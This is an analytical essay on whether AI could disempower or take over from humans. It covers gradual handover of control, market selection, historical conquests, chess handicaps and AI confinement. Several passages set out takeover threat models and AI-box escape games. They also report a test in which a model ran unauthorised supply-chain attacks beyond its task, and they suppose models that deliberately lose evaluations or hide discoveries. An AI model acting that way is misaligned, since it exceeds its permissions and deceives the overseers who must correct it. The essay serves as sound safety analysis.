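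States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated armies gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Such a state depends less on its citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Even an oil-rich dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated police would not face that risk.

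The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, spread and respond to much of what is published could keep such a belief in circulation. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in a model from another company. The harm was small and people made Sydney famous, so the episode is only weak evidence that a culture could sustain itself without people.

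Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can't be relied on to correct each other. If AI took most jobs, for instance, the government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income, but they say this would shift the burden of supporting people onto the state just as the state stopped needing its citizens. People who used to fund the government would now live on its payments, which would give it leverage over them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to influence policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

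In this account, people resemble Hegel's bondsman more than the master. They are like a servant whose employer has bought a machine to do his work, and who finds that most of his bargaining power came from being needed.

### How one firm might do it

Suppose an insurance company receives 10,000 storm damage claims a month. It starts by having an AI draft the decisions. A claims handler reads each file and draft before signing, so the work goes faster but people still decide who gets paid.

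After a year, the handlers correct only one draft in 500. Checking a draft takes $8 of a handler's time, so the checks cost $80,000 a month. The checks catch 20 mistakes a month, which would otherwise cost the company about $1,000 each, or $20,000 in total. By letting the AI settle claims itself, the company saves $60,000 a month, and its customers get their money the same day.

The company keeps a few people to audit 200 claims a month. With one error in every 500 claims, they find a mistake about every two or three months. A second AI can audit all 10,000 claims for less money, so the company would find it hard to defend keeping the slower, less thorough check. The second AI takes over the audits, and the directors read its monthly summary.

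By this time the company has stopped training new handlers. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to replace it, which makes the replacement more likely. When the last experienced handlers retire, nobody at the company can tell from a photograph of a damaged roof whether the payment is fair.

No AI has disobeyed anyone, and the directors can still set targets and, on paper, reverse every decision. But AI systems now carry out the whole loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that Chin and colleagues consider necessary for control. If both AIs undervalue older houses, the directors won't learn of it from the summary. The company was correct about the costs it counted, but it left out the value of having someone who could notice a new kind of mistake, because no such mistake had happened during the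 year it examined.

Hendrycks describes a similar path in advertising. A company at first gives its AI detailed instructions for each advertisement. After a successful year, it asks for a new campaign based on what worked before. An AI needs more freedom to carry out such an open-ended task, so the company may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire staff. People stop checking carefully after months or years without having to correct anything.

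### What competition does to a firm that refuses

Hendrycks argues that companies that resist handing control to AI will lose out to those that don't. A more cautious insurer could keep its claims handlers, but that policy would end if competitors drove the insurer out of business. This is the same argument from natural selection that he uses to predict which AIs will spread, applied here to the firms that use them.

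The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. People abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with one built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

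Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes in a population. If each firm sticks to its own policy, the equation reduces to

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Let $z$ be 1 for business handled by insurers that delegate fully and 0 for the rest, so its average $\bar{z}$ is the delegating insurers' share of the market. Business grows by a factor $w$ in a year, with average $\bar{w}$. The covariance measures how much delegation and growth vary together. Suppose delegating insurers have 10 percent of the market and grow by 20 percent a year, while the others grow by 10 percent. The covariance is 0.009 and the average growth factor is 1.11. Dividing the covariance by that factor shows that the delegating insurers gain about 0.8 percentage points of market share in the first year. At these growth rates, they would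 have half the market after about 25 years. If the delegating insurers grew by 50 percent a year instead, it would take about seven.

This can happen without any manager changing her mind, though in practice many would copy the faster-growing firms, which would speed it up. But the equation takes the growth rates as given and doesn't show that firms that delegate more always grow faster. If a bad error every few years drove away the delegating insurers' customers, the covariance could become negative and the cautious firms would gain market share. A regulator could also require human review at every insurer, which would remove the variation that selection depends on.

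Such rules are harder to make between countries, since no regulator has authority over them. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that rely on people for defense or economic planning to fear falling behind those that give AI more authority. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could prevent this kind of selection, but says it would have to be unprecedented. Gwern's prediction that agents will displace tools relies on the same competitive pressure.

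Although Hendrycks agrees that variety often improves a group's decisions, and that this may at first give AIs a reason to include people, he doubts that it would keep people involved in firms once AIs were better at all kinds of thinking. He compares this to adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which would not improve the jury's decisions.

### What people would lose

Bales devised his categories of domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement for cases where AI systems seize power. He set aside the slower route in which AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. The categories still help describe what people would lose in a voluntary handover.

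Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over someone. Power can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides how his players train, with their consent and for their benefit. A handover of control to AI might start out legitimate in the same way. But on one view Bales discusses, the ability to control people illegitimately is domination even if nobody uses it. On that view, if people could no longer withdraw their consent, AI systems running the army and the economy might dominate them even if the systems never gave an order.

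Kulveit and colleagues use the term "absolute disempowerment" for something close to incapacitation, the loss of the ability to build a good life. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable in a very rich economy. In the milder case, relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but their share of economic and political influence shrinks.

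Relative disempowerment is closest to disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their influence over the course of civilization. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions in some ways flourish more than ever but who have little influence over the states around them. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People might then live well but have no say in most of what happened.

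A voluntary handover seems most likely to begin with disenfranchisement, because people would probably notice and resist a loss of food or shelter much sooner. Bales leaves it partly open whether losing influence over civilization would count as disempowerment if humans could still have a flourishing society of their own. The answer depends on how much people should value deciding their own future, apart from how pleasant that future is.

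His analysis also brings the fourth position closer to the first. He observes that many AIs with limited goals might together disenfranchise humanity even if none of them aimed to, though he doesn't analyze this possibility. One of the claims he lists as relevant to whether AI could seize power is that people will voluntarily hand a lot of power to goal-driven systems. A takeover might therefore begin with the same sensible decisions as a peaceful handover.

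### How much AI developers have delegated

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's own AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May, meaning code accepted into the company's software. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure measures how much of the code Claude wrote, but not who decided what the code should do or how carefully anybody read it. This would correspond to the first step in the insurer's case, when the AI drafted decisions and people signed them.

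The 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "led" in August is closer to the second step, because leading work involves making decisions, even under supervision. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and it benefits from showing how much the AI it sells can do. As an AI developer, it is also likely to delegate to AI earlier than an insurer or a ministry would. Even so, the share of research that Claude led had grown from almost nothing in six months, which suggests that "gradual" disempowerment could happen quickly.

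Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures of control. These include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labor and capital. Such figures could show whether authority was moving to AI along with the work.

### Revocable delegation, legal power and earlier machines

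The obvious objection is that people who delegate a task have not lost control if they can take it back. An owner who hires a good manager may even gain control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because she becomes better at getting what she wants. Chin and colleagues also point out that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. For example, directors who no longer decide individual claims can still decide whether to sell home insurance.

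This objection is right about the early steps. In the second year the insurer could go back to human review within weeks, because the handlers would still be there. Ten years later, it would have to train people in a skill nobody at the company had. The insurer could avoid this by keeping a trained team, just as an airline can make its pilots practice flying by hand, but competition would put pressure on it to cut that expense. Whether people could take back control in practice would also depend on what else had come to rely on the AI.

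A second objection is that people have legal power that doesn't depend on their being useful. Pensioners vote and own property although most no longer work, and governments take their wishes seriously. Owners could likewise keep their shares in companies that employed nobody. Norway, which has large oil revenues, has remained a democracy, though it still taxes its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says, and automated policing might make protest ineffective. This could happen, but it isn't a reason to dismiss legal power. Pensioners live among working people whom the state still needs, so their position is weaker evidence than it looks. But Norway's example suggests that established institutions can survive a change in where a state gets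 its money. The argument seems most worrying for countries whose governments already resent having to answer to voters.

If owners do keep control, a few people would have power over everyone else through AI, and there may be no reversal between humans and AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that much of the existing debate is about this danger, but they add that power could also pass to AI systems at the expense of humans generally, because the work would be too fast, large and complicated for people to oversee. Owners would lose power too if they could no longer tell whether their companies were doing what they wanted.

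A third objection is that machines have taken over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic without disempowering people as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow jobs and left people to do more complex ones. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sums are worth doing. An AI may be able to choose the sums as well as do them, and also do the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

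This reply depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed people for much of their work, those people could demand wages and threaten to strike.

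## Does greater ability bring power over others?

The dominance argument assumes that a much more capable party tends to gain power over a less capable one. People who think power depends on resources reject this assumption. Nobody can test it on a superintelligence yet, so the evidence comes from other species, past conquests, the economics of delegation, chess, and tests of current AI systems, and it varies widely in quality.

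### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans dominate other apes because each human is better at thinking in general, children should outperform apes at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) checked this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward after it changed places, and six were about the social world, such as working out what someone was trying and failing to do. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the tests, and none had seen them before.

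| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, and much worse with the stick, but they were far better at learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for exchanging knowledge in groups, and that a general advantage in intelligence would not produce this pattern. But the children did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so the researchers also discuss another explanation, that humans are specially good at understanding hidden causes, which may include other people's intentions.

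The experiment compared toddlers with chimpanzees that averaged ten years old and orangutans that averaged six. It therefore gives some evidence about the abilities humans start with, but little about how far an educated adult is ahead of a chimpanzee.

The tests may also miss important differences between species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes. Ravens also scored much like the apes in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Either the tests are too crude to detect differences in ability between these species, or the species are closer in ability than most people would guess.

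### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

Being good at copying others gives a toddler no power over anyone, but people who copy each other can accumulate knowledge over thousands of years. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, think this is why humans came to live in nearly every habitat on land. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at things like planning, but they deny that anyone is smart enough to work out alone how to survive in the Arctic.

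Their best example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became trapped in the ice at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. It was the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration, with an extensive library and three years' food, but all the men died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbor means "lots of fat." When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he went to the Netsilik for lessons in sewing clothes from skins, driving dog sleds and catching seals. His whole crew survived both winters and went on to make the first complete voyage through the Northwest Passage.

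Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik and about two years to use it, but they lacked knowledge that the Netsilik had inherited.

A society can also lose such knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions. The group then had no kayaks or bows for about forty years, even though its numbers were falling and these tools would have helped it get food. People remembered that kayaks existed but could not work out how to build one. They relearned how from Inuit who arrived from Baffin Island in about 1862.

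*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* attributes this kind of knowledge to many people of modest intelligence, who each improve on what they inherit or choose between existing methods. Over generations, they can produce things that no genius could invent. Sometimes individual cleverness does harm. Bitter manioc, for example, contains cyanide, which people remove by leaching and toasting it at length. Small amounts of cyanide have no taste but do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who shortened the process because the food tasted just as good would slowly poison her family.

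The size and structure of the group also matter. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces human culture to the way hunter-gatherers move between camps and cooperate with unrelated people. An idea from one camp can then reach another and combine with what people there already know.

All this weakens the simplest version of the dominance argument, in which one brilliant mind outwits everybody else. It is less of a problem for Bostrom and Ngo, who already count culture and coordination as part of the human advantage. But it changes what people should look for in AI. A system that reasons brilliantly but works alone may be in the position of Franklin's crew, while many systems that build on each other's discoveries would be more like the humans who spread across the world.

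### Whether AI systems have the same advantage

AI systems already have part of it. A language model starts with much of what people have written, so it inherits more knowledge than any person could gain by reading. Copying also makes that knowledge easy to pass on. A kayak builder has to teach each apprentice, and her skill may die with her, but when a developer trains a model to do something new, every later copy can do it.

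However, what one copy works out during a task does not automatically reach the others. Someone has to save it and pass it on, or the copies need a way to leave each other notes. The written record also leaves out much of what people know how to do. An AI that has read everything about kayaks may be somewhat like the Polar Inuit, who knew what a kayak was but not how to make one.

A more hopeful difference is that people can learn from AI and use its discoveries, such as a drug or a proof, whereas chimpanzees could not copy the bow and arrow. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that humans mostly displaced earlier human-like species because those species could not share innovations well. Since then, he says, sharing has let most of the world benefit from even the biggest inventions.

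This helps people only if the AI reports what it finds and they can understand it in time. An AI that kept a discovery to itself would have the kind of advantage that humans had over chimpanzees. Even if AI systems were fully honest, they could probably spread a new skill among themselves much faster than people can, since copying a model takes minutes or hours and training an engineer takes years. So AI seems likely to have the second advantage eventually, perhaps to a greater degree than humans.

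### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals look like the closest precedent for the second species argument, because they and modern humans were much more alike than humans and gorillas are. They lived in Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, around the time modern humans moved in. According to *Living on the edge*, the most commonly accepted explanation was that modern humans outcompeted them for food, thanks to better technical skills, greater cognitive ability, a wider diet or larger social networks. It adds that some prehistorians dispute that the first modern humans were superior.

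Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, used models to show that Neanderthals might have died out just because there were so few of them, even if they had matched modern humans in intelligence, social life and culture. Small groups suffer from inbreeding and from Allee effects, such as the difficulty of finding a mate when people are scarce. They are also vulnerable to bad luck, such as nine of the next ten babies being boys. The models show only that Neanderthals could have died out this way.

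Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to rate possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6. Small population size ranked first, with an average of 4.44. The cognitive advantages of modern humans averaged only 2.19, below their social advantages at 3.19. Respondents disagreed strongly about the role of competition with modern humans in general. The survey measures opinion, and fewer than a third of the experts invited by email replied. Still, citing the Neanderthals as a clear case of a smarter species winning goes beyond what most of these specialists believe.

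Genetic evidence published since then fits a fragile population. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) combined ten new sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, with 49 existing ones. Most late Neanderthals, from Spain to the Caucasus, belonged to one lineage that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. Their numbers fell sharply after about 45,000 years ago. Modern humans were spreading through Eurasia around then, so competition as well as bad luck could explain the decline.

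*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* lists estimates of Europe's Neanderthal population that range from 5,000 to 150,000. Some Neanderthals may have disappeared through interbreeding rather than by losing a contest with modern humans. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* considers whether repeated small migrations of modern humans gradually absorbed them.

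The case is therefore weak evidence for either side of the debate about AI. Humanity, with more than eight billion people, also does not share the weakness that most specialists emphasize.

### Three conquests by small forces

Human history has clearer examples of a small group gaining power over a large one. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three of them to argue that an AI might take over even if it starts with a small share of the world's resources.

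Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting, and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

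Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the conquerors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and taught them to use it. He attributes the rest to strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors had learned from earlier campaigns. They were good at judging whom to recruit and when they could get away with breaking a promise.

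The most common objection points to disease. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro found the Incas suffering from plague and civil war. After readers pressed him on this, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos. He later withdrew the caveat, saying that he had read three long history books and that his original claims were correct. Afonso's campaign is his best evidence because it involved neither plague nor civil war, but Afonso aimed to hold ports, not to rule the empires behind them.

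Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), also object that stories about a handful of Spaniards leave out most of the people who fought. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so at least 98% of the attackers were not Spanish. Many of these allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs and could have described the war as their own victory, won with some Spanish help.

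Kokotajlo counts the alliances as part of the conquerors' skill, which is fair. The Spanish later broke their treaties with the allies and came to rule them as well, which also supports his view. He suggests that an AI takeover might follow the same pattern, with one group of people using AI advisers to defeat another and the advisers ending up in charge of both.

But diplomacy works only when there is somebody to recruit. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to Mexico to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. He had much the same technology as Cortés, but Florida had no emperor to kidnap and no empire with resentful subjects. Four of the men eventually reached Mexico. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, but Narváez's failure shows how much depended on where they landed.

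None of the conquerors had the advantage in intelligence over the people he fought that a superintelligence would have over humans. The cases show that a group with modest advantages in weapons and experience can sometimes build an empire with a small force. Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might do for an AI what experience did for Cortés. That is possible, but it is the claim in dispute, and the conquests cannot settle it.

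### Employers who know less than their agents

Economists have studied a more peaceful version of the question for decades. In a principal-agent problem, a principal (such as a shop owner) hires an agent (such as a manager) who knows things the principal does not and has somewhat different aims. If the manager would have taken the job for $50,000 but gets $60,000 because the owner can't tell how hard she works, the extra $10,000 is an agency rent.

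Hanson argues that this research does not support fears of an AI catastrophe. Researchers have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions and noisy results, but they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else being equal. Most models assume that agents are perfectly rational, and still predict only modest rents. As an example, he says it is far from obvious that a twelve-year-old king or queen would be worse off choosing abler advisers.

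Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, searched extensively and consulted specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, which is the case people worry about with AI. Nearly all the other papers assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The results also depend heavily on the details of each model, so a finding about sales staff may not apply to other agents.

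An example from Russell shows why the assumption about known actions matters. Someone asks a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it invents a catalyst that does so quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nobody had forbidden this because nobody had thought of it. A model in which the principal has already considered every possible action leaves out this kind of disaster. Hanson replies that critics can accuse any theory of making unproven assumptions, and that people who think AI is radically different should have to show that it is. He is right about the burden of argument, but two papers don't provide much reassurance.

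Rents are also a narrow measure. If a gardener overcharges his employer and uses the money to buy a gun and rob her, economists count the overcharging as a rent but not the robbery. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. AI systems would gradually accumulate these rents until they had more influence than people, and the theory would not cover what they did next.

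Models of delegation usually assume that courts will enforce the contract. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) presents the economics and law of agency as a robust framework for many of the problems that AI agents raise. That seems reasonable for agents that courts can restrain, through their owners if necessary. Carlier and Davidson point out that the assumption of enforcement fails if an AI is too powerful for human institutions to punish.

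Real child monarchs have fared very differently. Louis XIV of France became king at four, and his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, amassed one of the largest fortunes in Europe while running the country for him. Louis kept his throne and ruled in person after Mazarin died. Edward V of England became king at twelve, in 1483. Within three months his uncle and protector had taken the crown as Richard III, and Edward disappeared.

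Both men were more capable than the boys they served. But Mazarin was an Italian-born churchman with no claim to the throne, and his position depended on the crown, while Richard was a royal duke with his own soldiers. A less capable principal seems to be safest when the agent has no independent source of power. This fits Luuk's emphasis on access and is also a reason to worry about agents that can earn money or copy themselves.

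### Skill against material in chess

Chess makes it possible to measure skill and resources separately. The Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1 divided by 1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points makes it 0.99. The best chess programs are so far above the best humans that in a normal game a human has almost no chance.

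But the formula is for games in which both sides start with the same pieces. People have tested how many pieces an advantage in skill is worth by matching strong programs against grandmasters, with the program starting with less material. In 2016, the program Komodo, playing with handicaps such as a missing pawn, beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2.5 to 1.5 over four games. In 2020, it played six games without one of its knights against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5 to 1.

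The formula can turn the second result into a price for the knight. If the handicap is worth $h$ rating points and the program's lead is $d$, its expected score becomes

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(h - d)/400}}$$

Komodo scored one sixth of the points, which corresponds to $h - d$ of about 280, so the missing knight outweighed its lead in skill by about 280 points. Six games are too few to take that number literally, but the knight clearly outweighed the lead. An enormous advantage in skill was enough to make up for a missing pawn but not a missing knight.

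However, how much a knight handicap helps a human depends on the program. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces, and one version has beaten grandmasters at fast chess from a knight down. An ordinary program chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it is behind it tends to pick moves that lose slowly. The newer versions choose moves that lead to positions where a human is likely to go wrong. A handicap that is safe against one strong opponent may therefore be unsafe against an equally strong one that is better at predicting human mistakes.

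Chess partly supports both sides. As defenders of confinement would expect, a large enough advantage in material beats any amount of skill. With only a king and one pawn, the program would lose to a competent player with a full set of pieces. But people tend to underestimate how large an advantage they need, and the amount can change when the opponent improves.

A game with fixed rules can't show much more than this. In chess, both players see the whole board, pieces can't be persuaded to change sides, and each game starts from the same position. Outside chess, an AI could find options that nobody knew existed and keep its gains from one conflict to the next. People can also do things that chess players can't, such as calling in help, refusing to take part, or shutting the AI down before it acts. It is hard to say whether real conflicts favor skill more or less than chess does, because some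 of these differences increase the advantage of skill and others reduce it.

### AI against people in recent tests

AI systems now compete directly with people at some of the skills that could bring power. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI outperformed debate champions and professional fundraisers at persuasion. This is strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that human experts are near a natural limit. But the study tested single decisions, and a donor can give once and then forget about it. Cortés needed allies who would keep fighting for him when the war was going badly, and the study does not show that an AI could win that kind of loyalty.

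In hacking, the best comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes its tests of two OpenAI models in a fully simulated environment. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real targets will later install. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, without being asked and against targets outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent.

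The newer model gained unauthorized access nearly five times as often, as the dominance argument would predict. But the result does not show whether Astra is better at such attacks or just more inclined to try them. The simulation also does not show how Astra would do against a company whose security staff were using an equally capable model to look for intruders.

Taking power would require completing long projects as well as succeeding at single tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons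 of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warned that it cannot measure reliably beyond that with its current tasks.

Recent estimates suggest that the horizon doubles about every four months. If that continued, it would grow from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week in about five months, and to a 2,000-hour working year in a little over two years. The trend may not continue, and succeeding half the time is not very reliable for an AI that is scheming. If a plan needed ten such tasks in a row and the AI got only one try at each, the plan would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An AI that could notice its mistakes and try again would do far better, unless those mistakes alerted the people watching it.

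METR's tasks are mostly software problems, with no opponent trying to stop the model. They measure capability but are weak evidence about power, since outside the tests banks freeze accounts and employees get suspicious. The other results share this limitation to varying degrees. AI systems are catching up with or passing people at the separate skills a takeover would need, but nobody has shown that these skills together would give AI lasting power over people who resist.

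### An observation that would settle the question

The chess matches suggest a way to test this. Researchers could have AI systems compete for money, access and allies over several months in a realistic simulated economy, against people who had good AI tools and knew they had a rival. The researchers would vary how much each side started with to find the head start at which the people won half the time.

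A single result would be hard to interpret, but repeating the test with each new generation of models would show a trend. If more capable models needed a smaller and smaller share of the starting resources to win, even as people's tools improved, the skeptics would be wrong about the main point. If the head start people needed stopped growing, further gains in intelligence would no longer be bringing the AI more power, and the dominance argument would be much weaker.

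The test would have to reward models for doing their best, because otherwise a model that lost on purpose would look safe. It would also have to let them try things the designers had not thought of, since a simulation with a fixed list of moves is only a more complicated chess game. A result between the two extremes might be the most useful in practice, because it would show roughly how large a lead in resources people need to keep.

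## Can a confined AI be useful, and has confinement held?

People could try to keep their lead in resources by confining an AI while they use its work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this can't succeed. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they accept that an AI's owners could easily stop it from affecting the world by sealing its computers inside thick concrete and keeping everybody away. The AI would then be safe but useless. Developers want it to cure cancer or invent new technology, and once people act on what it tells them, it affects the world through them.

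Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. If it helps her build something no human could have designed, she will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't understand. They write that the AI then has arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" They stress that the AI doesn't need to manipulate Alice, who may willingly follow its instructions because her employer pays her to.

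This version of the dilemma leaves out a middle option, in which Alice refuses to do anything she doesn't understand. She would give up inventions that are beyond her, but she could still use ideas she can follow and would never have had herself. How useful those ideas are depends on how much information has to leave the confinement and how hard it is to check.

### How much has to come out

Suppose a drug company asks a confined AI which of the roughly one million compounds in its library is most likely to work against malaria. The AI can identify one compound with twenty yes-or-no answers, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. The answer could be worth billions, and the AI can't use it to pass along a design of its own because the company wrote the list. The worst it can do is name the compound in the library that would do the most damage before anyone noticed.

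Suppose the company asks for new software to run its laboratory, and the AI sends a one-megabyte file. The file contains eight million bits, so the AI has chosen it from $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible files. It might be 20,000 lines of code. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour would need 100 hours, and she would have to understand how the lines work together as well as what each one does. An AI that gave a thousand yes-or-no answers a day would take about 22 years to send as many bits.

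Restricting an AI's output to a few bits limits how much of the result can be the AI's own invention. When people write the options, they can consider beforehand what would happen if the AI picked the worst one, which they could not do for every possible one-megabyte answer. Fewer bits do not always mean less danger, since a single "yes" can be disastrous if the question is whether to launch a missile.

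### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Defenders of confinement reply that people can often check an answer they could not have found. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 1,022,117 takes a while with pencil and paper, but anybody can multiply 1,009 by 1,013 in a minute. If the number has many hundreds of digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, but it can still check them instantly. The check is just as reliable when the factors come from a hostile superintelligence. Formal proofs have the same advantage, which is why Bengio's Engineer AI would supply them.

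But multiplying two factors shows whether they are correct, and nothing else about them matters. Most inventions aren't like this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the user of an invention needs to know that it does what it is supposed to do *and nothing else*. The drug company can test whether the laboratory software runs its experiments correctly, but would find it much harder to show that the software will never do anything unwanted on some date in 2031.

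People use things they don't fully understand. Doctors used general anesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, relying on experience and trials. But a trial is good evidence partly because ordinary drugs aren't designed to pass it while hiding their harms. An AI with bad goals might choose a drug whose side effects begin a year after the trial ends.

Ordinary quality control has a similar weakness. Suppose an inspector tests 100 of a machine's 10,000 parts, picked at random. If careless manufacturing left one part in a hundred defective, she has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one bad part. If an AI designed a single part to fail, she has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Even testing every part would not reveal a fault that appears only when the parts work together.

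So the reply is strong in mathematics and some parts of software, where people can state the whole requirement and check it mechanically. It is weaker in medicine and engineering, which include much of what people want a superintelligence for. The dilemma is best understood as a trade-off that is mild for some tasks and severe for others.

### The AI-box games

Some people think a gatekeeper could simply refuse to let the AI out. In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing this in games played over text chat, with himself as the confined AI and another person as the gatekeeper. The AI won if the gatekeeper agreed to release it before time ran out, and otherwise the gatekeeper won. The gatekeeper had to keep listening for at least two hours but could refuse for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real money or favors, and both players agreed to keep the conversation secret.

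Yudkowsky won both games that year. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he wrote that he later played three more for larger stakes, won one and lost two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. According to LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, another player, Justin Corwin, played 26 games with no time limit and won many but not all. In 2013, a player called Tuxedage reported on the forum that he had lost one game and later won two.

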